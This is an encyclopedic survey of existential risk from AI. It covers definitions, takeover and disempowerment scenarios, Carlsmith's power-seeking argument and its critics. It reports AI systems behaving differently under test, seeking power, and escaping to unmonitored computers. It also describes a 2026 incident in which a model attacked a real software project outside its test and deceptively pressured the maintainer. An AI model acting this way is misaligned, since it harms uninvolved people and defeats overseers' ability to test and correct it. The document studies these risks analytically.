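# Existential Risk from AI as a Public and Expert Concern

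## What "existential risk from AI" means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave it a systematic form from 2002 onwards. It became a public dispute in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents such warnings alongside the replies of critics like the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, who see them as speculation that draws attention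 away from harms AI does now. The two camps disagree about evidence, and they often use the same words for different events.

### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

Bostrom's original definition, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, covers any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such a catastrophe.

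Extinction is the obvious way to lose that potential. Ord adds unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns, and unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Writers on AI often also consider permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never again decide the course of their civilisation.

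A "catastrophic" risk, in careful usage, is one that humanity could survive and recover from. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply the word to disasters that affect about a tenth or more of the world's people, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. A catastrophe is existential if humanity cannot recover from it, and the death toll alone does not determine that. Bostrom classed even a world war or a decade-long Nazi-style empire as an "endurable" risk, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

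"Potential" is a slippery word, though. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if it means the best future still possible, then hardly anything destroys it, since some wildly improbable event could always put things right. She prefers to work with expected value, the average worth of humanity's possible futures weighted by how probable each one is. Write E for that value as things stand, E_C for what it would be if some event C were to happen, and E_X for what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. C is then an existential catastrophe when

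E − E_C > α (E − E_X)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves would accept 90 per cent or 50 per cent, and regards the vagueness as faithful to the concept. In plain terms, an existential catastrophe is anything nearly as bad as extinction. The yardstick works only for people who think early extinction would be enormously bad, and some ethical theories deny that.

### The basic AI terms

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. An AI agent uses such a model to act in the world with limited human oversight. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many of the best-known existential risk scenarios require superintelligence, although no definition of existential risk does.

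Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The goal it had learned matched the intended one only during training.

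Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include an AI system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction", while other definitions cover only cases with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviations that people can easily contain, "bounded" losses that they can contain at great cost, and "strict" losses that are permanent and as severe as extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain to place.

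Loss of control and existential catastrophe are different. People may regain control after terrible damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even if they cannot, the result need not be extinction and could range from a dystopia to "complete marginalization of humanity".

### Three routes

People who fear an existential catastrophe from AI usually have one of three scenarios in mind. In the simplest, people use AI to cause the catastrophe. Discussion of this scenario focuses mostly on biological and chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. Generating a list of molecules is far short of building a weapon, let alone ending humanity, but the misuse scenario has the advantage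 of requiring no assumptions about AI systems' goals.

In a takeover scenario, AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended and gain enough power that people cannot stop them. The usual argument for why they would seek power is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" picture of AI risk, in which an abrupt event settles the future, and she regards it as the conventional one.

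Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence that could happen without a malicious actor or an AI revolt. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on them. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI became a better and cheaper substitute for human work at nearly every task, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that did not. Money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens had a voice. Each loss would make the next harder to resist, because companies could spend their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Eventually,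 humans would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption about substitutes. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people moved on to others, and labour's share of output held steady. If some human work stays indispensable, people will keep some leverage. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs from the loom and the calculator because it competes with people across almost all mental work, including the work they would have moved on to.

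Kasirzadeh's alternative to the decisive picture, "accumulative" risk, resembles Kulveit's account but ends differently. Smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, wear down institutions until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Kulveit's world may never collapse, and its economy could grow strongly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose control. That is more plausible for Kulveit's booming economy than for Kasirzadeh's fragile one, which would have to keep paying for chips and data centres as it broke down.

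One route can also make another easier. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a competitive rush to hand decisions to machines as "passive" loss of control. Such a rush could leave a hostile system with less to take by force.

### Four hard cases

Suppose somebody uses AI to design a plague that kills nine people in ten, leaving around 800 million survivors. This would not be an existential event under US federal law. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", and has a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that seriously set back civilisation. On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, whether the plague is existential depends on what the survivors manage to do. If they had a 95 per cent chance of regaining the future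 they would otherwise have had, and failure would leave a future of little value, the plague would reduce expected value by about 5 per cent, far short of Greaves's threshold. With the same death toll but only a 5 per cent chance of recovery, the loss would be about 95 per cent and would pass the threshold.

People who disagree about the plague therefore mostly disagree about recovery. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates in his 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a disease with 99.99 per cent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Rebuilding an advanced civilisation would be harder, but Grey and Segerie, who do consider it, still rate permanent collapse as extremely improbable.

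People also disagree about whether a comfortable world that humans can no longer steer would be an existential catastrophe, and more facts about AI would not settle the disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment. People stay rich through share ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems make the decisions and almost all economic activity comes to serve ends that mean nothing to humans. In the "absolute" version, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to eat. Anyone who equates existential risk with extinction will say that relative disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues see it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, and if the loss is permanent, it meets Ord's definition. On Greaves's measure, the answer depends on what makes a future valuable. Someone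 who thinks self-government is itself part of a good future will see a great loss, but someone who cares only about how well lives go may see little, unless the AI economy has used up resources that could have supported many more good lives.

An extinction-only definition excludes a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent but kills relatively few people. Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia" includes it, and Grey and Segerie list it among their existential risks. The difficulty is telling whether a regime is permanent. One that fell after ten years would be merely endurable in Bostrom's scheme, but nobody living under it could be sure that it would fall. Greaves imagines a regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling before humanity dies out. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, that small chance preserves it and there has been no existential catastrophe, which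 she finds absurd. Defining potential as expected value gives the more sensible answer that a catastrophe has occurred, because nearly all the probability has moved to bad futures.

The pattern reverses in the last case, where humans freely hand the world over to AI successors and die out. The narrow legal definition clearly applies, but the broad philosophical ones may not. Bostrom's definition covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase he chose because he saw no reason to think that the biological species is what matters. In *Are existential risks just about humanity*, the research group Convergence Analysis cites Ord's remark that if people "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them. Greaves agrees that replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient,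 or at least create many beings whose lives go well.

This raises two disputes. The first is factual, since nobody knows how to establish that an AI system is sentient, and a universe full of intelligent machines that feel nothing might contain no value at all. The second is about loyalty, since many people would consider the end of humanity the worst possible outcome, however well its replacements were doing. Whether the handover was voluntary makes little difference under Bostrom's or Ord's definition. It would matter to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect such handovers to happen under competitive pressure, with those who refuse losing out to those who accept.

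### How the words slide in public debate

Few people in the public debate keep to any of these definitions. Swoboda and colleagues give examples from both sides. Among sceptics, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with risks that are "immediate" and "tangible". That contrast leaves out catastrophes that are both near and survivable. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, in her book *Unmasking AI*, moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without distinguishing them. Among the worried, Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms in a 2023 article. These are selected examples, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they show that prominent people on both sides blur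 the terms, but not how common this is.

Because the AI debate is mostly about extinction, Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives Bostrom's broad definition but then treats "existential" as interchangeable with extinction for its own purposes. The best-known public text on the subject, the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and does not mention disempowerment. The US statute defines existential risk as extinction, but it also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as a single category, which includes any threat that may do significant harm to human civilisation.

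Everyone understands the narrow meaning, but it allows an argument that AI won't cause extinction to pass for an argument against the whole concern. Vermeer's team at RAND asked whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or a heated climate, and concluded that it would be immensely hard, though not impossible. He was open about the limits of the question: "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us." The question also left out a permanent dictatorship and a rich world run by machines for their own ends.

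## The argument that AI could take control, and the objections

The takeover scenario rests on a chain of claims, and its critics reject different links. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the chain out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In simplified form, his six premises are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power is good for.
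2. They will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but look good enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, such as $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
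6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable premise. He thinks it unlikely that all the premises are true, but calls the chance that they are "disturbingly substantive".

Carlsmith's first premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They need not be superintelligent. Such a system must also plan, which means choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict their results. The model must be broad enough to predict, for example, what would happen if people tried to switch the system off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense, but it models only the game of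 Go.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it separates this danger from ordinary accidents. Fallout from a damaged nuclear reactor is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with more skill than they had.

### The version for lay readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, make a shorter and much more confident argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim, as quoted in Lawfare, that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

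AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how engineers make a modern AI model. They start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them slightly, over and over, until the outputs become useful, rather than designing the model part by part. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without knowing much about its DNA. Nobody can tell from the numbers how the finished system will behave in a new situation.

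They then argue that training does not reliably produce the goals the trainers intended. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food, because sweet food was rich in energy. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, a system that learned to win human approval might drug people to make them express happiness once it had more power than it had in training. It might also have some stranger preference that nobody could have guessed. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as people clear orangutans' forests because they want the land, though few wish orangutans harm.

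The last step in the argument is that humans would lose the conflict. AI systems can think faster than people, work without rest and copy themselves almost instantly. Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot predict how a superintelligence would win, just as nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will use to beat a human. They consider the result equally certain in both cases.

The "if" in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets Yudkowsky and Soares skip Carlsmith's question of whether anyone will build such a system. They combine his next three premises, and they predict death where he predicts a loss of power that might come about partly by peaceful means. Their certainty makes the book easier to attack. A good reason to think that people could sometimes contain a misaligned system would refute "everyone dies", but would only lower Carlsmith's estimate. Even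 a sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, wants to put "probably" before "dies". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book only partly explains some of its premises. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, as Steven Adler points out in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry that people may get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, when most engineering succeeds after many.

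### Can people build such systems, and will they?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a modest argument that superintelligence is possible. They note that physics permitted aeroplanes and nuclear weapons long before anyone could make them, and that no known law of physics requires silicon to remain inferior to brains. Carlsmith adds that a human brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

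Even if an AI takeover is possible, it may not happen soon or suddenly. Many accounts of takeover have relied on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster until, within a short time, it far surpasses any human. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. Computer chips have kept improving at a steady rate, but only because the number of researchers working on them has grown about eighteenfold since the early 1970s. A self-improving AI would also make the easiest improvements first, and its progress would depend on whatever was slowest to improve, such as hardware, data or the time needed to run experiments. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance,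 as in chess. He concludes that predicting an explosion requires much stronger evidence than its defenders have given.

Carlsmith largely accepts the point about evidence. He says the claim that such feedback loops explode rather than fizzle out "requires justification", but his own argument does not assume an explosion. The book does not strictly assume one either, since Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people through speed and numbers. If Thorstad is right, the danger remains, but people have more time to notice it and respond.

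The objection to the second premise used to be that nobody would need AI that plans, since translation software and protein classifiers do valuable work without pursuing goals in the world. Carlsmith took this objection seriously in 2021 and said he would find it a substantial comfort if planning systems turned out to have no special use. By 2026 that comfort has mostly gone, because AI agents are ordinary commercial products and companies compete to sell agents that can work for longer without help.

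Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an objection that still applies after this change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and reorganising work around the product are separate processes, each with its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned entire buildings around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A system would have to work well on less important decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a system that misread its instructions would fail at that earlier stage.

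Carlsmith answers with an analogy. Suppose scientists bred chimpanzees that were cleverer than humans and would design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gave them food and entertainment, but did not care about people for their own sake. The chimpanzees might behave perfectly in every trial, and during a pandemic it would be very hard to leave them in the laboratory. People would give them large tasks because they had done well on small ones, but that record would be weak evidence of what they would do with real power. Carlsmith also notes that an AI system could escape from testing before anyone chose to release it, and slow adoption by businesses would then offer no protection.

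Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the economy than for AI labs. The limits they describe on how quickly institutions adopt AI matter a great deal if AI can do great harm only after institutions depend on it, but much less if the dangerous system is one that a frontier lab is still testing.

### Why alignment might be the hard part

Carlsmith calls a system misaligned only when its unintended behaviour comes from a problem with its objectives. A trading program is misaligned if it competently pursues something its owner never wanted, but not if it loses money because it misjudged a share price. The first case is like an employee who steals from the company, and the second is like one who gives a bad presentation.

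Carlsmith gives three reasons why alignment could be harder than other kinds of safety engineering. First, people do not understand how the systems work, so they cannot predict their behaviour as engineers can predict a bridge's. Second, a system could behave well because it is being tested. Carlsmith cites an early, very simple case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. Organisms soon evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment. When he disguised the test, others evolved that replicated quickly only some of the time, and enough of them escaped deletion. Third, mistakes could do far more harm than in most engineering, because a capable system that had escaped might copy itself and become harder to stop, whereas a plane crash does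 not spread.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that the problem would arise in a truly intelligent system. Swoboda and colleagues quote her telling the newspaper El País in 2024 that if people built a superintelligence, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". In an older story about AI, a machine takes its orders too literally, as happened to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he could no longer eat. Mitchell's argument is a good reply to that story, because a superintelligence would know what the person giving the orders meant.

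However, a system could understand human values without caring about them. Carlsmith gives the example of a program trained to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win, even if it learned exactly what humans mean by "ought". Understanding human values could even make matters worse, since a system with other goals would need that understanding to work out what its testers hoped to see. Mitchell may still be right about the outcome, because it may be that training on human language and human feedback tends to instil concern for people along with knowledge of them. But that concern would result from the training methods rather than from intelligence alone.

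Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, has a more practical objection. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs it from his appearance on a podcast. He argues that engineers made jet engines safer by improving them over decades, without starting from a general theory of jet engine safety. He expects AI to develop in the same way, with engineers first building systems as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as they work up to smarter ones. He also thinks that AI designed around explicit objectives, including obedience to humans, would be easier to control than today's language models.

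Carlsmith replies that planes became safe partly through crashes, and that trial and error works when people can survive the errors. He thinks a better comparison is a laboratory storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Both men expect to learn from early failures, but they disagree about whether lessons from weak systems will carry over to systems that can recognise a test and plan around it.

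### Would AI systems seek power?

A flawed objective is not necessarily dangerous on a large scale. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town and neglects another. People may suffer, but the system doesn't threaten anyone's future unless it also, for example, breaks into other computers to improve its calculations or prevents engineers from replacing it. He expects capable planners with flawed objectives to behave this way because power helps with almost any goal.

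As a small demonstration, Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams still learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place so that the seekers could not use them. Carlsmith admits that the experiment is weak evidence about the real world, because the setting was very simple and the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

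LeCun's best-known objection is that AI lacks the evolutionary history that hardwired the urge to dominate into social species such as humans. He also argues that AI's makers have every incentive to make it submissive. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point when he jokes that women are already an example of a highly advanced intelligence without the conqueror's instinct.

Carlsmith thinks that the simple form of this objection misreads his argument, which claims only that power would be useful to AI, not that AI would enjoy it. Most people never try to start a billion-dollar company because they would be unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People seem unambitious partly because their rivals are about as able as they are and because laws and morals restrain them. A system with much greater abilities might be able to gain power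 with little effort.

Carlsmith takes another form of the objection more seriously. AI developers can deliberately try to create systems that don't seek power, whereas evolution was not directed toward that goal. Training might instil a habit of not even considering plans that involve seizing power, much as most people rarely consider murder. He says this would be "great news" but finds it delicate, because the system would have to understand perfectly well how power would help it and still consistently ignore that. He also says this part of his argument is among the most likely to mislead, because words such as "objective" and "plan" may fit AI systems less well than they fit people.

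LeCun's point counters the fear of AI that craves domination, as in films, but not Carlsmith's concern that AI could seek power as a means to other goals. Only experience with real systems can show how well developers can train AI not to do this.

### Why anyone would use a dangerous system

The fourth premise also requires people to use such a system, which looks foolish because unsafe products can do their makers great harm. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and an AI takeover would damage a developer more. Nor would a company sell a cleaning robot that killed cats. Carlsmith agrees that nobody would knowingly release a system that misbehaves in obvious ways, but he worries about useful systems that pass their tests. Developers may sincerely believe such a system is safe, or judge that a small risk is worth taking for money, national advantage or a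 cure for a disease. They may also expect a less careful rival to go ahead if they hold back. The more organisations can build such systems, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the risk.

Some critics argue that the danger comes entirely from human failings. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and reconstruct it roughly as follows. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious. Society can therefore reduce the danger by addressing those failings, for instance through better design, training and regulation. It has good reasons to do that anyway, so it has little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

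The first half of the argument is sound. Carlsmith's account of deployment depends on overconfidence and competition at nearly every stage, and rules that made developers more careful would help whether or not AI ever sought power. But the argument fails at its last step, because knowing which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. Preparing for a takeover is also compatible with reducing carelessness, unless society lacks the resources to do both.

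The claim that an AI disaster always requires human failings also has problems. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and behave sensibly, but whose results become dangerous in combination. A defender could call the failure to foresee this a human failing, but by that standard every technological disaster in history was due to human frailty, and the claim offers no guidance on what to do about AI. They add that people may not be able to overcome their limitations in time. Even leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

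### From seeking power to taking it

Many critics think the argument fails at the fifth premise. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares, identifies the weakest point as the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares greatly underestimate how easily people could keep control. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of building the conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If the word just means the ability to get whatever one wants, a superintelligence wins by definition, regardless of the facts about laboratories, armies or power stations.

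Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more detailed version, the argument from checkpoints for intervention. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass a series of points at which they could stop:

- They would have to build it.
- They would have to give up control of the energy, chips and data centres it needs.
- They would have to automate the economy so thoroughly that it no longer depended on human workers.
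- They would have to let it reach weapons of mass destruction.
- They would have to fail to switch it off.

Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humans because it would need them, as humans need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though from the misuse of AI.

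Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence. It could earn or steal money, break into computer systems, persuade people to help it, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do great damage. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and competitors would have to agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no frontier lab joined. This one case shows how hard it is to get competitors to agree, but it doesn't show that labs would refuse whatever the evidence.

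Their reply to the later checkpoints is open to Reason's complaint. They define superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including manipulation and strategy, and then infer that it would get past every barrier. Carlsmith considers weaker systems and takes the barriers more seriously. How far a skilled hacker gets depends on the defences at the time, which may include other AI. Computing power costs money, and a chip factory costs billions. Much scientific work needs laboratories and time, which are hard to hide. An AI system that outperforms the best individual may still be less capable than the best human organisations with their own AI tools. LeCun similarly says that many groups will build AI and that people can use the good systems against the rogue ones.

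But Carlsmith argues that AI could take control without any single system conquering the world. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, even though no one person or government rules the planet. If most of the leading AI systems were misaligned and ran most of the economy, humans could likewise lose control of their future to many competing systems. LeCun's defence would then fail, because it assumes that enough of the systems are good.

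The last objection is that early failures will frighten people into acting. Carlsmith expects such "warning shots" and thinks they might be enough. Accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and most societies have chosen not to clone humans. But he gives three reasons for doubt. First, recognising a problem does not solve it, and a quick fix may teach a system to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. Second, warnings may become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict when it would be caught, so a growing danger may look like a solved problem. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem.

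Fewer people dispute the sixth premise. As with a voluntary handover to AI successors, much depends on what the AI systems would do with the future. Carlsmith doubts the optimistic view that sufficiently intelligent minds all come to value the same good things, for the same reason that he doubts intelligence would bring concern for people. He allows that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but objects to a handover that people did not choose. The lack of choice is a strong moral objection, but it does not by itself make the outcome an existential catastrophe.

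### Evidence from 2026

For most of its history, this argument had only thought experiments and toy examples to support it, but both sides can now cite studies of AI systems in use. Sceptics can point to the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control, though it adds that they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The report also finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which supports Carlsmith's claim that good behaviour under test may become less informative. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's premises, had already listed the ability to distinguish tests from real use as a precondition for the danger.

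In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model acted against a real software project outside the test and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

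This bears directly on Mitchell's objection. The model could identify the harm and did it anyway, so in at least one system knowledge of human values did not guarantee respect for them. The incident also happened during testing, before the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could have offered any protection. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the model attacked one project under conditions that made attacks easier, which is far from gaining lasting power over people.

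Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may behave better only when they suspect a test, and the replays alone are not enough to determine which. Carlsmith predicted this difficulty for warning shots.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, it also thought the company's monitoring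 was weaker than it looked from outside.

Critics of the takeover argument can fairly cite METR's conclusion that the present risk is low, since METR looks for such dangers. Its reasoning is less reassuring, because it relies on limits to what today's systems can do, and developers are working hard to remove those limits. In Carlsmith's terms, METR thinks that today's systems could not take control if they tried, and it leaves open whether any of them would try.

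### Where named speakers part ways

Koçak and colleagues studied whether people who disagree about AI risk differ over facts, predictions or values. They used three language models to extract arguments from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, up to March 2026. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

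About 40 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect and 26 per cent were forecasts, while only 19 per cent concerned present facts and 11 per cent concerned values. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later comparison of speakers. The guests on one podcast are also a poor sample of everyone with an opinion. Still, the result fits the objections above, since hardly any of the critics say human extinction would be acceptable.

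One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Yampolskiy compares the task to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The first question concerns whether alignment can keep pace with capability, and the other two concern whether people could correct a failure. LeCun also argues that AI has no urge to dominate, but that claim is not among the points on which the two men disagree. Their conclusions are less opposed than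 they sound, because a danger can be manageable in practice even if nobody can guarantee safety for ever.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagrees with Yudkowsky even before the argument's first premise. He says that predictions of AI catastrophe are untestable, and that they are self-contradictory because they involve a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky answers with a specific sequence of events in which an AI system finds security flaws, escapes to unmonitored computers, and improves itself there.

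The charge of contradiction is the weaker of the two. Carlsmith's misaligned system is very good at doing something nobody wanted, which doesn't require it to be stupid. The complaint about testing was stronger when Andreessen made it in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can check whether models deceive their overseers or behave differently when they suspect a test, and some results have been bad. But researchers have no safe way to test whether a far more capable system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

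## What should be done: positions from prohibition to acceleration

People who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is can still want opposite policies, because the probability is only one part of the decision. By a simple calculation, delaying advanced AI is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the delay, r is the share of that risk the delay would remove, L is what a catastrophe would destroy, and C is the loss the delay would cause. Suppose L is the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and advanced AI would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would lose 30 million lives. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and expects a year's delay to remove a quarter of it should want the delay, because it would save 40 million lives on average. But a person who puts the risk at 10 per cent should oppose the delay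 if they expect rivals to carry on and only a fiftieth of the risk to be removed, because it would then save only 16 million lives on average.

The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out future generations and the question of who may risk other people's lives. But much of the policy dispute is about r. Campaigners for a ban think nothing else would remove much of the risk. Many people who build AI think a ban would fail, or would increase the risk by giving the lead to someone less careful.

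### Prohibiting superintelligence

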